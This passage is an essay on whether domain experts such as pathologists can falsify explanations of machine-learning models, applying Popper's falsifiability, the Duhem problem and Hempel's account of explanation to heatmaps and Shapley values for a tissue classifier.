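# Whether explanations of machine-learning models can be tested and refuted by domain experts

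## What a model explanation claims and who could show it wrong

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that develops methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. Many of these models are neural networks, which compute their answers from a very large number of adjustable values. Nobody, including the people who built the network, can tell from those values why a particular input led to a particular answer. Some neural networks are already in medical use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) mentions Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen, two tools for detecting cancer in tissue images that have regulatory approval.

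An XAI method takes a model, often together with one input, and produces something a person can inspect, such as a coloured map over an image, a list of features with scores, or a sentence. The aim is a model explanation, which is a claim about why the model gives the outputs it does, or about what in the world makes those outputs right. A domain expert, such as a pathologist or a chemist, may be able to notice when such a claim is false. Domain experts know the subject the model is used on, but not necessarily how the model or the explanation method works. Method experts know how these work, and few people have both kinds of knowledge. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, remark that the machine-learning specialists on pathology projects typically have only basic medical knowledge.

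A domain expert may be able to show that a model explanation is wrong without also being an expert in the method behind it, depending on what the explanation claims. That claim is often less clear than it looks.

### A tissue classifier and four ways of explaining it

*Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) uses the example of a neural network that labels images of tissue as cancerous or cancer-free. Developers divide a collection of correctly labelled images in two. On the larger part, the training set, a procedure adjusts the network's values step by step until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then try the network on the remaining images, the test set. Under the account of supervised learning in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024), the model has succeeded relative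 to those data if its accuracy on the test set is high. The procedure doesn't require the network to use tumour cells, so the network may rely on anything that separates the two groups of images.

A heatmap colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the label. Hägele and colleagues made theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output value and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a relevance score. They scaled the scores to between −1 and 1 and showed pixels that count towards the label "cancer" in red and pixels that count against it in blue. Grad-CAM, another common method, produces a coarser map from gradients, which measure how sharply the output changes as values inside the network change.

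LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It alters the image many times, for example by hiding patches, records how the network's answer changes, and fits a much simpler model that approximates the network for images close to the original. The user sees either the image with all but the most important parts blacked out or a list of features with weights.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. For a model, the players are input features (the size of the nuclei, say, or the density of glands) and the winnings are the model's output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the value of feature i as

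φᵢ = (1/M!) · Σ_R [ v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R) ]

where M is the number of features, R runs through every order in which the features could join the team, S_R is the set that joined before i, and v is the output one should expect from the model when only the features in that set are known. In words, φᵢ is the average change in the expected output when feature i becomes known.

A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest change to an image that would have changed its label. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) built a tool that generates counterfactual tissue images, shifted towards the other label. They showed pathologists the transition from the original to the altered image and asked which features had appeared or vanished.

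### From an output to a hypothesis

Suppose the heatmap for one image is bright red over a cluster of cells. One person might take this to mean that the label would change if those pixels were different, another that the network responds to the shape of those cells, and a third that the cells are tumour. The heatmap is compatible with all three statements, and any of them could be false while another is true. There is nothing to refute until somebody makes such a statement. The heatmap is an explanation output, the raw product of the method. An explanatory hypothesis is a falsifiable statement of what that output means.

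Several papers distinguish the output of an explanation method from an explanation. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) call the Grad-CAM picture only a measurement. They compare it to the view through a nineteenth-century microscope, which could show an observer a mitochondrion but not its role in producing energy. In *A Framework for Falsifiable Explanations of Machine Learning Models*, Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2021) object that heatmap methods don't define a valid explanation. They reserve the word for a hypothesis that connects the output with the physical sample, and they tested one on bowel tissue in Bochum. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, add that the hypothesis never comes from the output alone, since someone has to combine it with knowledge of the domain. They also report a stronger criticism from the philosophers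 Páez, Krishnan and Buijsman, who think the word "explanation" is largely misguided in XAI because the outputs are nothing like the propositions that make up an explanation. If we ask for an explicit hypothesis, we can accept this point about the outputs and still use the methods as a source of ideas.

Not everyone thinks the extra step is needed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on models that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) already treat a heatmap as a claim that the more strongly coloured words were more relevant to the model's decision. Researchers can test that claim by erasing the highest-scoring parts and checking whether the decision changes. This view has some merit, because the convention for reading a heatmap limits what its colours can mean. But "relevant" can still be read in many ways. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022)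 proves that, for widely used methods, a positive score for a feature does not in general mean that raising the feature would raise the output, which is probably how most people would read it. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out that LIME and Shapley-based scores can be expected to differ on the same model even when both are accurate, because they rest on different assumptions.

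Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on American health-survey data to predict whether a person would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then computed Shapley values in two ways. The interventional version breaks the statistical ties between features, and for a linear model it reduces to βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the feature's weight times its distance from the average. Body mass index has a weight of zero, so its score is zero. The observational version keeps the ties. Body mass index is correlated with waist circumference and the other features, so knowing it helps one guess what the model will predict, and it receives credit. This credit shows that body mass index carries information about the model's prediction, not that the model uses it. A reader who sees only a score next to the words "body mass index" cannot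 tell which of these claims is meant.

### Claims about the model and claims about the world

Some hypotheses about the red cluster concern the network ("it relies on these cells"), and others concern the tissue ("these cells mark the disease"). Boge and Mosig (2025) draw a related distinction between two senses of XAI. In the narrow sense, XAI explains how the model itself works. In the broad sense, it also covers whatever in the world accounts for the model's success, such as a biological mechanism that leaves a pattern in the data. LIME can serve both purposes. Their distinction does not exactly match the one between claims about the model and claims about the world. For example, particle physicists have statistically removed a known physical quantity from a network's data and seen the network's performance collapse. Boge and Mosig count this technique as XAI only in the broad sense, because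 it showed which information the network had been using but not how. Yet "the network uses this quantity" is a claim about the network. Sorting claims by what they are about is more useful for refutation, because testing a claim about the model takes different evidence from testing a claim about the world.

Which method is better also depends on the target. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when the features were ranked by interventional Shapley values, so these are better for showing applicants what the bank's model responds to. For the other target, they took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. The observational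 ranking recovered more of those 40 genes than the interventional ranking did when the model used only a few of them.

For the tissue classifier, the two claims can be true or false independently of each other:

| "The network relies on the highlighted area" | "The highlighted area marks the disease" | How this can happen | What the pathologist sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | The network uses tumour cells and the map shows it | Red over tumour |
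| True | False | The network uses a blemish and the map shows it | Red over a blemish |
| False | True | The network uses a blemish but the map lands on tumour | Red over tumour |
| False | False | The network uses tumour cells but the map lands on a blemish | Red over a blemish |

The last column has only two different entries. A pathologist looking at the map can sort the cases by what the tissue is, but not by what the network does.

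Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. For a domain expert, plausibility depends largely on how well the explanation agrees with what he or she already believes about the subject. Innani and colleagues draw much the same contrast for pathology between causal validity (whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction) and causability (whether the explanation fits established knowledge of tissue). They hold that clinical trust requires both.

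Hägele and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model and produced a faithful explanation of it. In every image of cancer, they replaced a five-by-five-pixel square in the top left corner with a single colour, close enough to the usual stain that it was hardly visible in some images. A network trained on these images reached 100% accuracy on the test set, and its heatmaps concentrated on the corner. A pathologist would call such a heatmap wrong about cancer, but it correctly and usefully shows what the network relies on. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that measures rewarding agreement with human knowledge will therefore unfairly mark down a faithful explanation whenever the model itself is implausible. Networks can also learn to rely on irrelevant features that nobody planted. Boge and Mosig's 2024 paper describes a network for finding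 pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to recognise images from an emergency-room device, where pneumonia was more common.

The opposite error is harder to catch because nobody objects to an explanation that looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component, trained on sentences people wrote, writes a sentence to justify the model's decision. If such a component were attached to the tissue classifier, it could write a medically sound description of irregular nuclei while the network was responding to a corner square. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone relies on it for a serious decision, and give the example of a judge weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

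An expert who says "that is wrong" may be objecting to the model or to its explanation, and may not have decided which. The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* suggests that when a map highlights tissue folds or scanner artefacts, the model may have learned a spurious correlation. That inference holds only if the map is faithful to what the model used. If it is not, the model may be sound and the explanation method at fault.

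The expert may also be mistaken, or may be judging a different hypothesis from the one proposed. Hägele and colleagues checked their melanoma classifier on five large image sections, and in two of them, lymphocytes (immune cells) that had moved into the tumour received small positive scores. Lymphocytes are not cancer cells, so the hypothesis that the highlighted cells are tumour cells is wrong about them. But lymphocytes often accompany tumours, so the hypothesis that the highlighted cells tend to occur where there is tumour may well be true. And if a network picked up a real sign of disease that no pathologist had yet described, a heatmap that accurately showed what the network used would look like a mistake to the expert.

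### Three questions about refutation

"Can a domain expert refute the explanation?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question about a model explanation is whether it is falsifiable, in Karl Popper's sense of ruling out some possible observation. The answer depends on how the hypothesis is worded. "The network found something important in this region" rules out almost nothing. "If this region is covered, the network will no longer answer 'cancer'" rules out a result that anyone with access to the network could check for in seconds.

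Evidence from the domain can refute some claims based on model explanations but not others. A laboratory can test "the red area of the heatmap is tumour" by staining the same piece of tissue. The direct evidence for "the network relies on the red area" comes from running the network again on altered images, and no fact about the tissue settles it. Boge and Mosig (2024) argue that a failed laboratory test calls both the heatmap and the network back into question. That seems right, but the stain alone will not show which is at fault. They also observe that nobody can alter a patient's tissue to match a generated counterfactual image, so the corresponding claim about the world rarely gets a direct test. Žigutytė and colleagues accordingly treat their images as faithful to the classifier, not as direct inferences about biology, and assess the biology separately.

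The remaining question is whether someone who doesn't know the method could refute the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg say that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. This argument applies to experts in the method as much as to pathologists, but it only concerns judging by inspection. Either group might still be able to test an explanation by experiment. A pathologist who has never heard of a gradient can read a stained section and watch how the network's output changes as a colleague covers up cells.

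A domain expert who doesn't know the explanation method may be unable to work out which observation would count against its output. Suppose a doctor sees body mass index listed as an important feature for a mortality model, knows that the model never received it, and declares the explanation refuted. The doctor would have found a real error if the explanation used interventional Shapley values, but not if it used observational ones, which can assign importance to a feature the model never received. The doctor could learn this only from someone who knows the method or from a hypothesis written out in plain words beforehand.

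## Popper's falsifiability applied to model explanations

Karl Popper (1902–1994) proposed that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by experience, a criterion meant to separate empirical science from logic, mathematics and metaphysics. Central to his philosophy of science is stating a hypothesis in advance, clearly enough for other people to contradict it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) list 27 open problems, including the lack of criteria for when an explanation is falsifiable. Part of their concern is accountability, because people often ask for an explanation to find out who is responsible for an error, and a wrong explanation can put the blame on someone who had no part in it. They suggest Popper's criterion as a guiding principle but do not work out what it would require of a heatmap. The machine-learning researchers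 Leavitt and Morcos have also called for falsifiable work on interpretability.

### What a heatmap hypothesis rules out

In the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) points out that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. A single black swan refutes that conclusion by modus tollens: if T is true then P is true; P is false; therefore T is false. Finding that P is true, however, does not prove T. Popper calls a theory that has survived severe tests "corroborated", which means only that nobody has yet found a reason to discard it. He denies that passing tests makes a theory even probable. A hundred heatmaps with red over tumour therefore do not establish that a network's red areas always lie over tumour, but a single red area over healthy tissue contradicts that claim.

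In *Falsifiability*, the fourth chapter of the same book, Popper turns this into a definition. Basic statements are singular statements of observable fact, such as "there are no tumour cells at this spot on this slide". The potential falsifiers of a theory are the basic statements that contradict it, and a theory is falsifiable if it has at least one. Many basic statements contradict "It will rain here tomorrow", but none contradicts "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow".

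The claim "these pixels mattered" has hardly any potential falsifiers. Its most natural meaning is that some change to those pixels would have changed the network's output. Popper calls a statement that claims only that something exists "purely existential", and he counts such statements as unfalsifiable because no number of failures to find the thing rules out its existence. A patch of a digital image has a finite number of possible versions, so someone could in principle try them all. But a patch of three by three pixels, with three colour channels and 256 levels in each, already has 256²⁷ versions, a number with 66 digits. The claim is also nearly always true, since changing almost any pixel is likely to shift a network's output by some tiny amount.

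Longo and colleagues give an example of how little we learn from the claim that part of an image mattered. A heatmap highlights a twenty-year-old's teeth as the reason for the label "young adult", but the network may be responding to the whiteness of the teeth or to the smile, and the map looks the same either way. Somebody could try to falsify the claim that the network responds to white teeth by darkening the teeth in the picture and checking whether the label stays, but either result would fit the vaguer claim that the teeth mattered.

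Popper thought an explanation that fits every outcome was defective, however convincing it seemed. In his lecture *Science*, the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he contrasted Einstein's theory of gravitation, which observations of a solar eclipse in 1919 could have refuted, with the psychology of Alfred Adler. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could explain both by feelings of inferiority: the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Heatmaps can be explained in the same way. Someone can say that the network has learned to recognise cancer if the red lies on the tumour, or that it has learned to use the surrounding tissue if the red lies beside it. Longo and colleagues say that the stories people build around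 heatmaps are sometimes "elaborate guesses at best".

Falsifiability comes in degrees, and Popper held that a theory conveys more about the world the more it excludes. He wrote of natural laws that "the more they prohibit the more they say". Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, retell one of his examples, which compares the hypothesis that a law has the form of a straight line with the hypothesis that it has the form of a parabola. Three measured points can be enough to refute the straight line, but some parabola will pass through almost any three points, so it takes at least four to refute that hypothesis. Hypotheses about the tissue classifier differ in the same way:

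| Hypothesis | What would contradict it | Who could observe this |
|---|---|---|
| "These pixels mattered" | Nothing that anyone could find in practice | Nobody |
| "Hiding the red area will lower the score for cancer" | The score stays the same or rises | Anyone who can run the network |
| "The red area on this slide contains tumour" | A stain shows no tumour cells there | A pathologist |
| "On every slide, the red areas contain tumour and the other areas do not" | Any red area without tumour, or any tumour outside the red | A pathologist |

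The last hypothesis excludes everything the third one does and much more, so it is more falsifiable. It is also probably false, because a network might need only part of a tumour to reach its answer. Popper did not think that a hypothesis should be avoided because it was probably false, since people learn something definite when a bold hypothesis fails. The hypothesis about hiding the red area cannot be ranked this way against the two about tumour, because it concerns the network's behaviour and its potential falsifiers do not overlap with theirs.

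### How many contrary slides make a refutation

In *Falsifiability*, Popper requires a reproducible effect, not just a single odd observation, before giving up a theory. Somebody must have described the effect in a low-level hypothesis, which he calls a falsifying hypothesis, and that hypothesis must have passed tests of its own. It can be as modest as "there is a family of white ravens in the New York zoo", which would refute "all ravens are black" because anyone can go and check.

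Layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same heatmap every time for the same image and network, so repeating the computation cannot show whether a stray red area came from a speck of dust or a bad stain. Reproducing the effect means finding it again in other tissue. In the melanoma study by Hägele and colleagues, lymphocytes received positive scores, which suggests a falsifying hypothesis: "this network's maps give positive scores to immune cells inside melanomas". If this held up on new slides, it would refute the claim that the network's maps mark only tumour cells. Hägele and colleagues saw the effect in two image sections, which is a reason to look further but probably not a refutation.

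Hypotheses about heatmaps are rarely universal. A realistic one would be that at least 90% of the areas marked red contain tumour, rather than all of them. Buchholz and Raidl note that Popper's idea does not extend directly to probabilistic hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory stains one red area from each of 20 patients and finds tumour in only 14. If the true rate were exactly 90%, a result at least this bad would occur by chance about 1.1% of the time. Even finding no tumour in any of the 20 areas would be possible, with a probability of one in 10²⁰. No such result strictly contradicts the hypothesis, so modus tollens does not apply.

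Later in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper answered that scientists should adopt a rule of treating sufficiently improbable outcomes as excluded. Someone then has to decide how improbable is sufficient. The 14 out of 20 refute the claim if the laboratory rejects hypotheses whenever the result had less than a 5% chance of occurring, but not if it sets the limit at 1%. Boge and Mosig cite the arbitrariness of such thresholds, along with difficulties in defining falsifiability at all, as reasons to replace Popper's account with a Bayesian one, in which evidence raises or lowers the support for rival explanations by degrees. They keep his demands that a hypothesis have definable conditions for rejection and be precise enough for people to state them. The arbitrariness does less harm if the laboratory fixes its threshold before anyone stains a slide, because neither the developers nor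 the pathologists can then move it to suit the result. But the outcome is still an agreement to reject the hypothesis, which is weaker than a proof that it is false.

Buchholz and Raidl mention this difficulty while arguing for a thesis of their own, which concerns how networks learn. They argue that training is itself a process of falsification. A network with a given set of values amounts to a prediction rule h, which assigns a label h(x) to every input x. Its average error on the n training examples is

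Rₙ(h) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ, h(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is the correct label for example xᵢ and ℓ measures how far the prediction is from it. Each training step adjusts the values and so produces a new rule. On their account, the new rule falsifies the old one if its average error is lower, and the averaging protects against freak examples much as Popper's reproducible effect does. They also find a parallel to Popper's preference for simple hypotheses, since training tends to settle on small values. They acknowledge that training goes over the same fixed data again and again, whereas Popper expected scientists to look for new evidence that might overturn a theory.

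Even if training a network is analogous to falsification, that does not make explanations of the network falsifiable. Training rejects prediction rules, which are not claims about why the network answers as it does. Hägele and colleagues trained a network on images with a coloured square planted in a corner, and training gave no reason to reject the rule "a coloured corner means cancer" because the rule fitted all the data. Boge and Mosig also treat testing explanations separately from the correspondence between training and falsification.

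### Who must be able to carry out the test

In a passage quoted in idiolect's blog post *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), Popper attributes the objectivity of science to the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" rather than to unbiased scientists. A scientist may be convinced that a theory is unassailable, but this will only challenge competitors to attack it. Objectivity in this sense is inter-subjective, meaning it depends on what different people can check and criticise. *Popper on Objectivity*, a study of how his views developed, describes a thesis as objective to the extent that it is open to such criticism.

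Popper holds that scientific statements are objective if different people can test them. His text supports the weaker reading of this requirement, that any suitably trained person must be able to test a claim, rather than the stronger one, that people outside the method must be able to. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he asks that scientists be able to present a statement with a description of the experimental arrangements, so that anyone who has learned the relevant technique can test it. A chemist need not be able to check an astronomer's spectra. By this standard, a claim about layer-wise relevance propagation is objective if method experts in other laboratories can test it, even if no pathologist can.

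The technique a person needs to test an explanation depends on the hypothesis. To test "the relevance scores in each layer add up to the network's output", one must know how the explanation method distributes the scores. To test "the red areas contain tumour", one must know how to stain tissue and read the result. Pathologists already know this, so they can run the test even if they don't know how the explanation method works. Whoever words the hypothesis therefore determines who is competent to refute it, though they may not notice.

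Popper's remarks about competitors give a further, though inconclusive, argument for involving domain experts. If the only people able to test an explanation are those who built the method, or colleagues who use it in their own papers, there may be plenty of co-operation but little hostility. Pathologists have less to lose if the heatmaps turn out to be wrong. But rival method experts would also supply the missing hostility, so the argument supports involving independent critics, not pathologists specifically. The stronger reason for involving pathologists is practical, since they have to act on the explanation. It is reasonable to require that they be able to test a medical tool's explanations, but this requirement does not follow from Popper's account of objectivity.

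Popper did not accept feelings of conviction or doubt as grounds for rejecting a scientific statement. By his standard, an expert who rejects a model's explanation has to assert something that contradicts it and explain how to test that assertion. Saying that a heatmap looks wrong is not enough, but a pathologist could claim that the area at the upper left is scar tissue and that a stain for collagen will show it. If other pathologists disagree about what the slide shows, Popper's advice is to keep testing until they reach a statement they can agree on.

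### The Duhem problem

Most predictions depend on more than the hypothesis that scientists want to test. Buchholz and Raidl trace this point to the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem (1861–1916). Scientists need further claims, called auxiliary assumptions, to get from a hypothesis to something they can observe, and when the observation goes against them, any of those claims may be at fault. For the tissue classifier, the claims are:

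- H: the network relies on tumour when it labels an image "cancer".
- F: the red areas of the map show what the network relies on.
- A: the stain and its reading are sound. The stain marks tumour cells and nothing else, the stained section lines up with the image, and the pathologist reads it correctly.
- O: the stained section will show tumour cells in the red areas.

H and F together imply that the red areas are tumour, and A connects this to what the pathologist will see. In symbols, the argument is

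(H ∧ F ∧ A) → O

and if O turns out to be false, what follows is

¬H ∨ ¬F ∨ ¬A

The failed prediction shows that at least one of H, F and A is false. It rules out only one of the eight possible combinations of true and false, the one in which all three are true.

If a stained section shows no tumour in a region that the map marks as important to the network, a pathologist can check the result. The laboratory can stain the section again, add a piece of known tumour as a control, or have a second person read the slide without seeing the map. If the result holds, the network may rely on something other than tumour, the map may misrepresent a network that does rely on tumour, or both the network and the map may be wrong. The first case calls for retraining the network and the second for a better explanation method. A pathologist who cannot assess whether the map represents the network correctly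 cannot tell these cases apart by looking at the tissue.

Suppose the developers had presented the map with the words "as you can see, the network relies on tumour". They were then asserting both H and F. Once A is secure, the failure of O still refutes that combined claim, and the pathologist needed no knowledge of the explanation method to show it. But the pathologist cannot conclude that the network is unreliable, although that conclusion may be more tempting and, if mistaken, more damaging.

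The hypothesis can also be framed so that testing it does not require the faithfulness assumption F. Let W be the claim that the areas this method marks red, on images that this network labels "cancer", contain tumour. W and A together imply O, so if A is sound and O is false, W is false. Schuhmacher and colleagues have this kind of hypothesis in mind when they require an explanation to connect the output with the physical sample. However, W does not describe what the network relies on. A program that ignored the network and coloured tumours red would also satisfy W. An unfaithful map can also mark tumour by chance, so a stain that confirms the prediction does not establish H or F.

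### Popper's rules against rescuing a hypothesis

Popper knew that a determined defender can always save a hypothesis by blaming something else. He attributed this objection to an imaginary "conventionalist", a philosopher who regards the laws of nature as conventions that people adopt, and conceded that it was logically incontestable. He replied that falsifiability depends on how people treat a theory as well as on its form, and that scientists should decide in advance not to use certain methods of saving a theory. *Falsifiability* lists four such methods, all available to someone defending a heatmap.

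The defender can add an auxiliary assumption after the fact. If the red areas contain immune cells, the defender might say that the network relies on tumour "and sometimes on what surrounds it". Popper would forbid this change because it rules out less than the original explanation, and he accepts a new assumption only if it makes the whole system more testable. The defender might instead say that the network also relies on dense clusters of immune cells, and will therefore mistake some inflamed but healthy tissue for cancer. A pathologist can check this new prediction on a set of inflamed slides. Popper would allow this change, provided everyone treats the amended explanation as a new hypothesis and tests it afresh. He sees no harm in minor excuses about a single measurement that nobody can repeat, such as that the section tore during staining.

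It is not always obvious which repairs to a theory are legitimate. Popper's example of a bad one was the hypothesis that moving bodies contract, which FitzGerald and Lorentz introduced to reconcile their theory with the Michelson-Morley experiment. He wrote that the hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences, but in a later footnote he admitted that this was a mistake and that it was only less testable than Einstein's special relativity.

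A change of definition can also protect a hypothesis from refutation. Popper mentions the view that the melting point of lead is part of what "lead" means, so that a similar metal with a different melting point would not be lead. No experiment could then refute the statement about the melting point. Assumption F can be protected in the same way. If "what the network relies on" means "whatever receives a high relevance score", the map is faithful by definition, and any failed prediction must be due to the network or the stain. Popper allows terms to be redefined, but only openly, and he treats the result as a modified theory that must be tested again.

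The developers' remaining two ways to avoid refutation both involve questioning the critic. They may doubt the pathologist who read the slide. Popper's rule is that they must accept an inter-subjectively testable experiment or answer it with a counter-experiment, such as a second stain. They may also say that the critic does not understand the theory, which here means that a pathologist is not qualified to judge a heatmap. This is sometimes true, as with the doctor who misreads the score for body mass index, but then a method expert can write down the formula and show that the score was to be expected. Popper says that defenders may not merely appeal to derivations that somebody will discover in future. The same reasoning would bar developers from claiming that "an expert would see why this is consistent" unless the expert supplies the argument.

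These rules make it harder to escape refutation, but they do not solve Duhem's problem, because they do not identify which of H, F and A is false. They only require anyone who blames one of them to accept a further test. Popper believed that well-designed experiments could often decide between two rival hypotheses. Here, someone could hide the red area that contains no tumour and run the network again, then restore that area and hide the tumour instead. If the label changes only in the first case, the network probably relies on the red area, which counts against H. If the label changes only in the second case, that counts against F. A pathologist could easily follow this experiment, but it also assumes that the network does not react to the covering patch itself, and a method expert is more likely to know when that assumption fails.

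The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whom Buchholz and Raidl discuss, described how scientists cope with this regress. An astronomer's observation depends on the telescope and on the theory of optics behind it, and either could be wrong. Astronomers agree to treat both as background knowledge while they test something else. Lakatos concluded that falsification is a scientific community's decision to reject a hypothesis, not a proof that the hypothesis is false. Pathologists can treat a standard stain as background knowledge because they know from long experience where it fails. Treating F this way is much harder to justify, because explanation methods can disagree about the same model. If a community simply agreed that its heatmaps were reliable, it would be ignoring the assumption most likely to be wrong.

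### Explanations that are hard to vary

Some poor explanations are falsifiable. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation must also be hard to vary, meaning that its details are so closely tied to what they explain that changing one of them spoils it. Deutsch's example of a poor explanation is the Greek myth that the seasons result from a marriage contract between Hades and the daughter of the goddess Demeter. Another deity or a different contract would explain the seasons just as well. The myth is falsifiable, because if Demeter's sadness brings winter to the world, winter should come everywhere at once, yet Australia has summer when Greece has winter. But a believer could easily adjust the story, perhaps by having Demeter send the warmth south.

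Many interpretations of heatmaps do not meet this demand. Suppose a red cluster is said to mean that "the network relies on irregular nuclei". If crowded glands and darker staining occur in the same place, the map fits those explanations equally well. The hypothesis becomes harder to vary once its proponents add predictions that the alternatives do not share. For example, the red should also appear over irregular nuclei where the glands are not crowded, and lightening the colours of the image should make no difference. A pathologist is well placed to suggest such predictions because they know which features usually occur together in tissue and where they occur separately. A method expert may never think of the alternatives. Domain experts can therefore improve an explanation before anyone tests it, even if they cannot assess F.

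Boge and Mosig make a related comparison with the "just so stories" that the biologists Gould and Lewontin criticised in 1979. Some evolutionary biologists looked for a useful function behind every trait, and with enough effort they could always find one. Boge and Mosig do not conclude that explanations by adaptation are unscientific, since biologists have successfully tested particular ones. They likewise recommend that nobody accept the most plausible reading of an XAI output until it has been tested against further data.

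Being hard to vary is difficult to use as a strict criterion because there is no agreed way to measure it, and a network may have no tidy explanation to find. A network might combine dozens of weak cues and give nearly the same answers if it lost any one of them. An accurate account of such a network would be easy to vary, so preferring explanations that are hard to vary could favour a neat but false one. Habaraduwa doubts that models trained on examples provide good explanations at all. Even in a decision tree, whose rules anyone can read, the cut-off for a feature does not explain why the feature matters, and people have to work that out for themselves. Deutsch's demand is therefore more reasonable for hypotheses about a disease, where there is presumably a mechanism to discover, than for hypotheses about what a particular network relies on.

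## What other accounts of scientific explanation require of a test

Popper's criterion applies to any empirical hypothesis, whether or not it explains anything. Other philosophers have tried to say what an explanation is, and their answers determine how one can fail. It may be false, fail to imply what it is supposed to explain, or answer a different question from the one asked. A pathologist can find some, but not all, of these faults without knowing how heatmaps work.

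Räz observes that philosophers have never agreed on one theory of scientific explanation. Explanation methods are not tied to particular theories either. Boge and Mosig (2025) point out that the same heatmap might help somebody discover a law-like connection or work out a mechanism. The tumour heatmap can therefore serve as an example for all the main accounts.

### Explanations as derivations from laws

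In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) treat an explanation as an argument. Its conclusion, the explanandum, is a sentence describing what is to be explained. Its premises, the explanans, are general laws and sentences about particular conditions. One of their examples is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room inside. It then rises because the mercury expands more than the glass did. The laws of thermal expansion and the facts about this thermometer together imply the drop and the rise. Popper held a similar view, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes Hempel's statement of it as the most detailed and influential.

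Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation:

- R1: the explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- R2: the explanans contains general laws, and the derivation needs them.
- R3: the explanans has empirical content, meaning that experiment or observation could test it, at least in principle.
- R4: the sentences in the explanans are true.

Testability is therefore part of the definition, although R3 is strictly redundant, because an explanans that implies a sentence about an observable event already has an observable consequence. Hempel and Oppenheim list R3 separately because people had offered explanations that violated it. Some biologists, for instance, explained living things by an "entelechy", or vital force. Nobody could see an entelechy, and its believers had no laws about it that would let them test it indirectly. Nobody can see a gravitational field either,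 but physicists can test claims about it indirectly because they have laws about its strength and about how objects move in it.

The statement "the network labelled this image 'cancer' because of the red area" fails R1 and R2, since it contains no law from which the label would follow. Hempel and Oppenheim discuss a similar case, in which a car overturned "because" a tyre burst at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. They regard such accounts as incomplete, useful at best for pointing to a correlation and a direction for research. A complete version for the tissue classifier might be:

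- L: this network labels an image "cancer" whenever clusters of irregular nuclei cover more than a tenth of it.
- C: clusters of irregular nuclei cover a fifth of this image.
- E: the network labels this image "cancer".

A pathologist can refute C by examining the slide. An image with enough irregular nuclei would refute L if the network labeled it "cancer-free", and a pathologist is well placed to look for such an image. Neither refutation requires knowing how the heatmap works.

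To be law-like, L must also hold for images that nobody has tried, not only summarize past results. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), imagines a school board whose members all happen to be bald. Their baldness does not support the claim that another man would be bald if he were a member. "Every test image with irregular nuclei received the label 'cancer'" may be true by accident in the same way, if all those images came from one hospital's scanner.

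Under R4, if a well-supported explanans turns out to be false, the account was never an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring strong evidence instead of truth, but then the same account could be a correct explanation one year and not the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, Hempel later distinguished potential explanations, which meet the first three conditions, from confirmed ones, which people believe to be true but which may be false. A hypothesis about a heatmap starts as a potential explanation, and testing can at most make it a confirmed one.

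In the 1965 book, Hempel requires that all hypotheses, including explanatory ones, be open to test by publicly ascertainable evidence, and that scientists be ready to abandon them if the evidence is unfavorable. Private conviction therefore does not count as evidence, but, as with Popper, the test need not be one that untrained people could carry out. *Testing hypotheses (cont.)*, a set of course notes on Hempel, uses the term "pseudo-hypothesis" for a statement that looks scientific but cannot be tested even in principle.

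### Why a familiar explanation may still be untested

Hempel and Oppenheim reject the popular idea that explaining something means reducing it to what is already familiar. The theory of relativity is less familiar than most of what it explains, and talk of vital forces sounds familiar but explains nothing. They add that familiarity varies between people and over time, so it cannot be a standard for judging explanations. They also borrow an example from the sociologist Edgar Zilsel. If a town has been heavily bombed, it is as easy to understand its people becoming defiant as it is to understand them losing heart.

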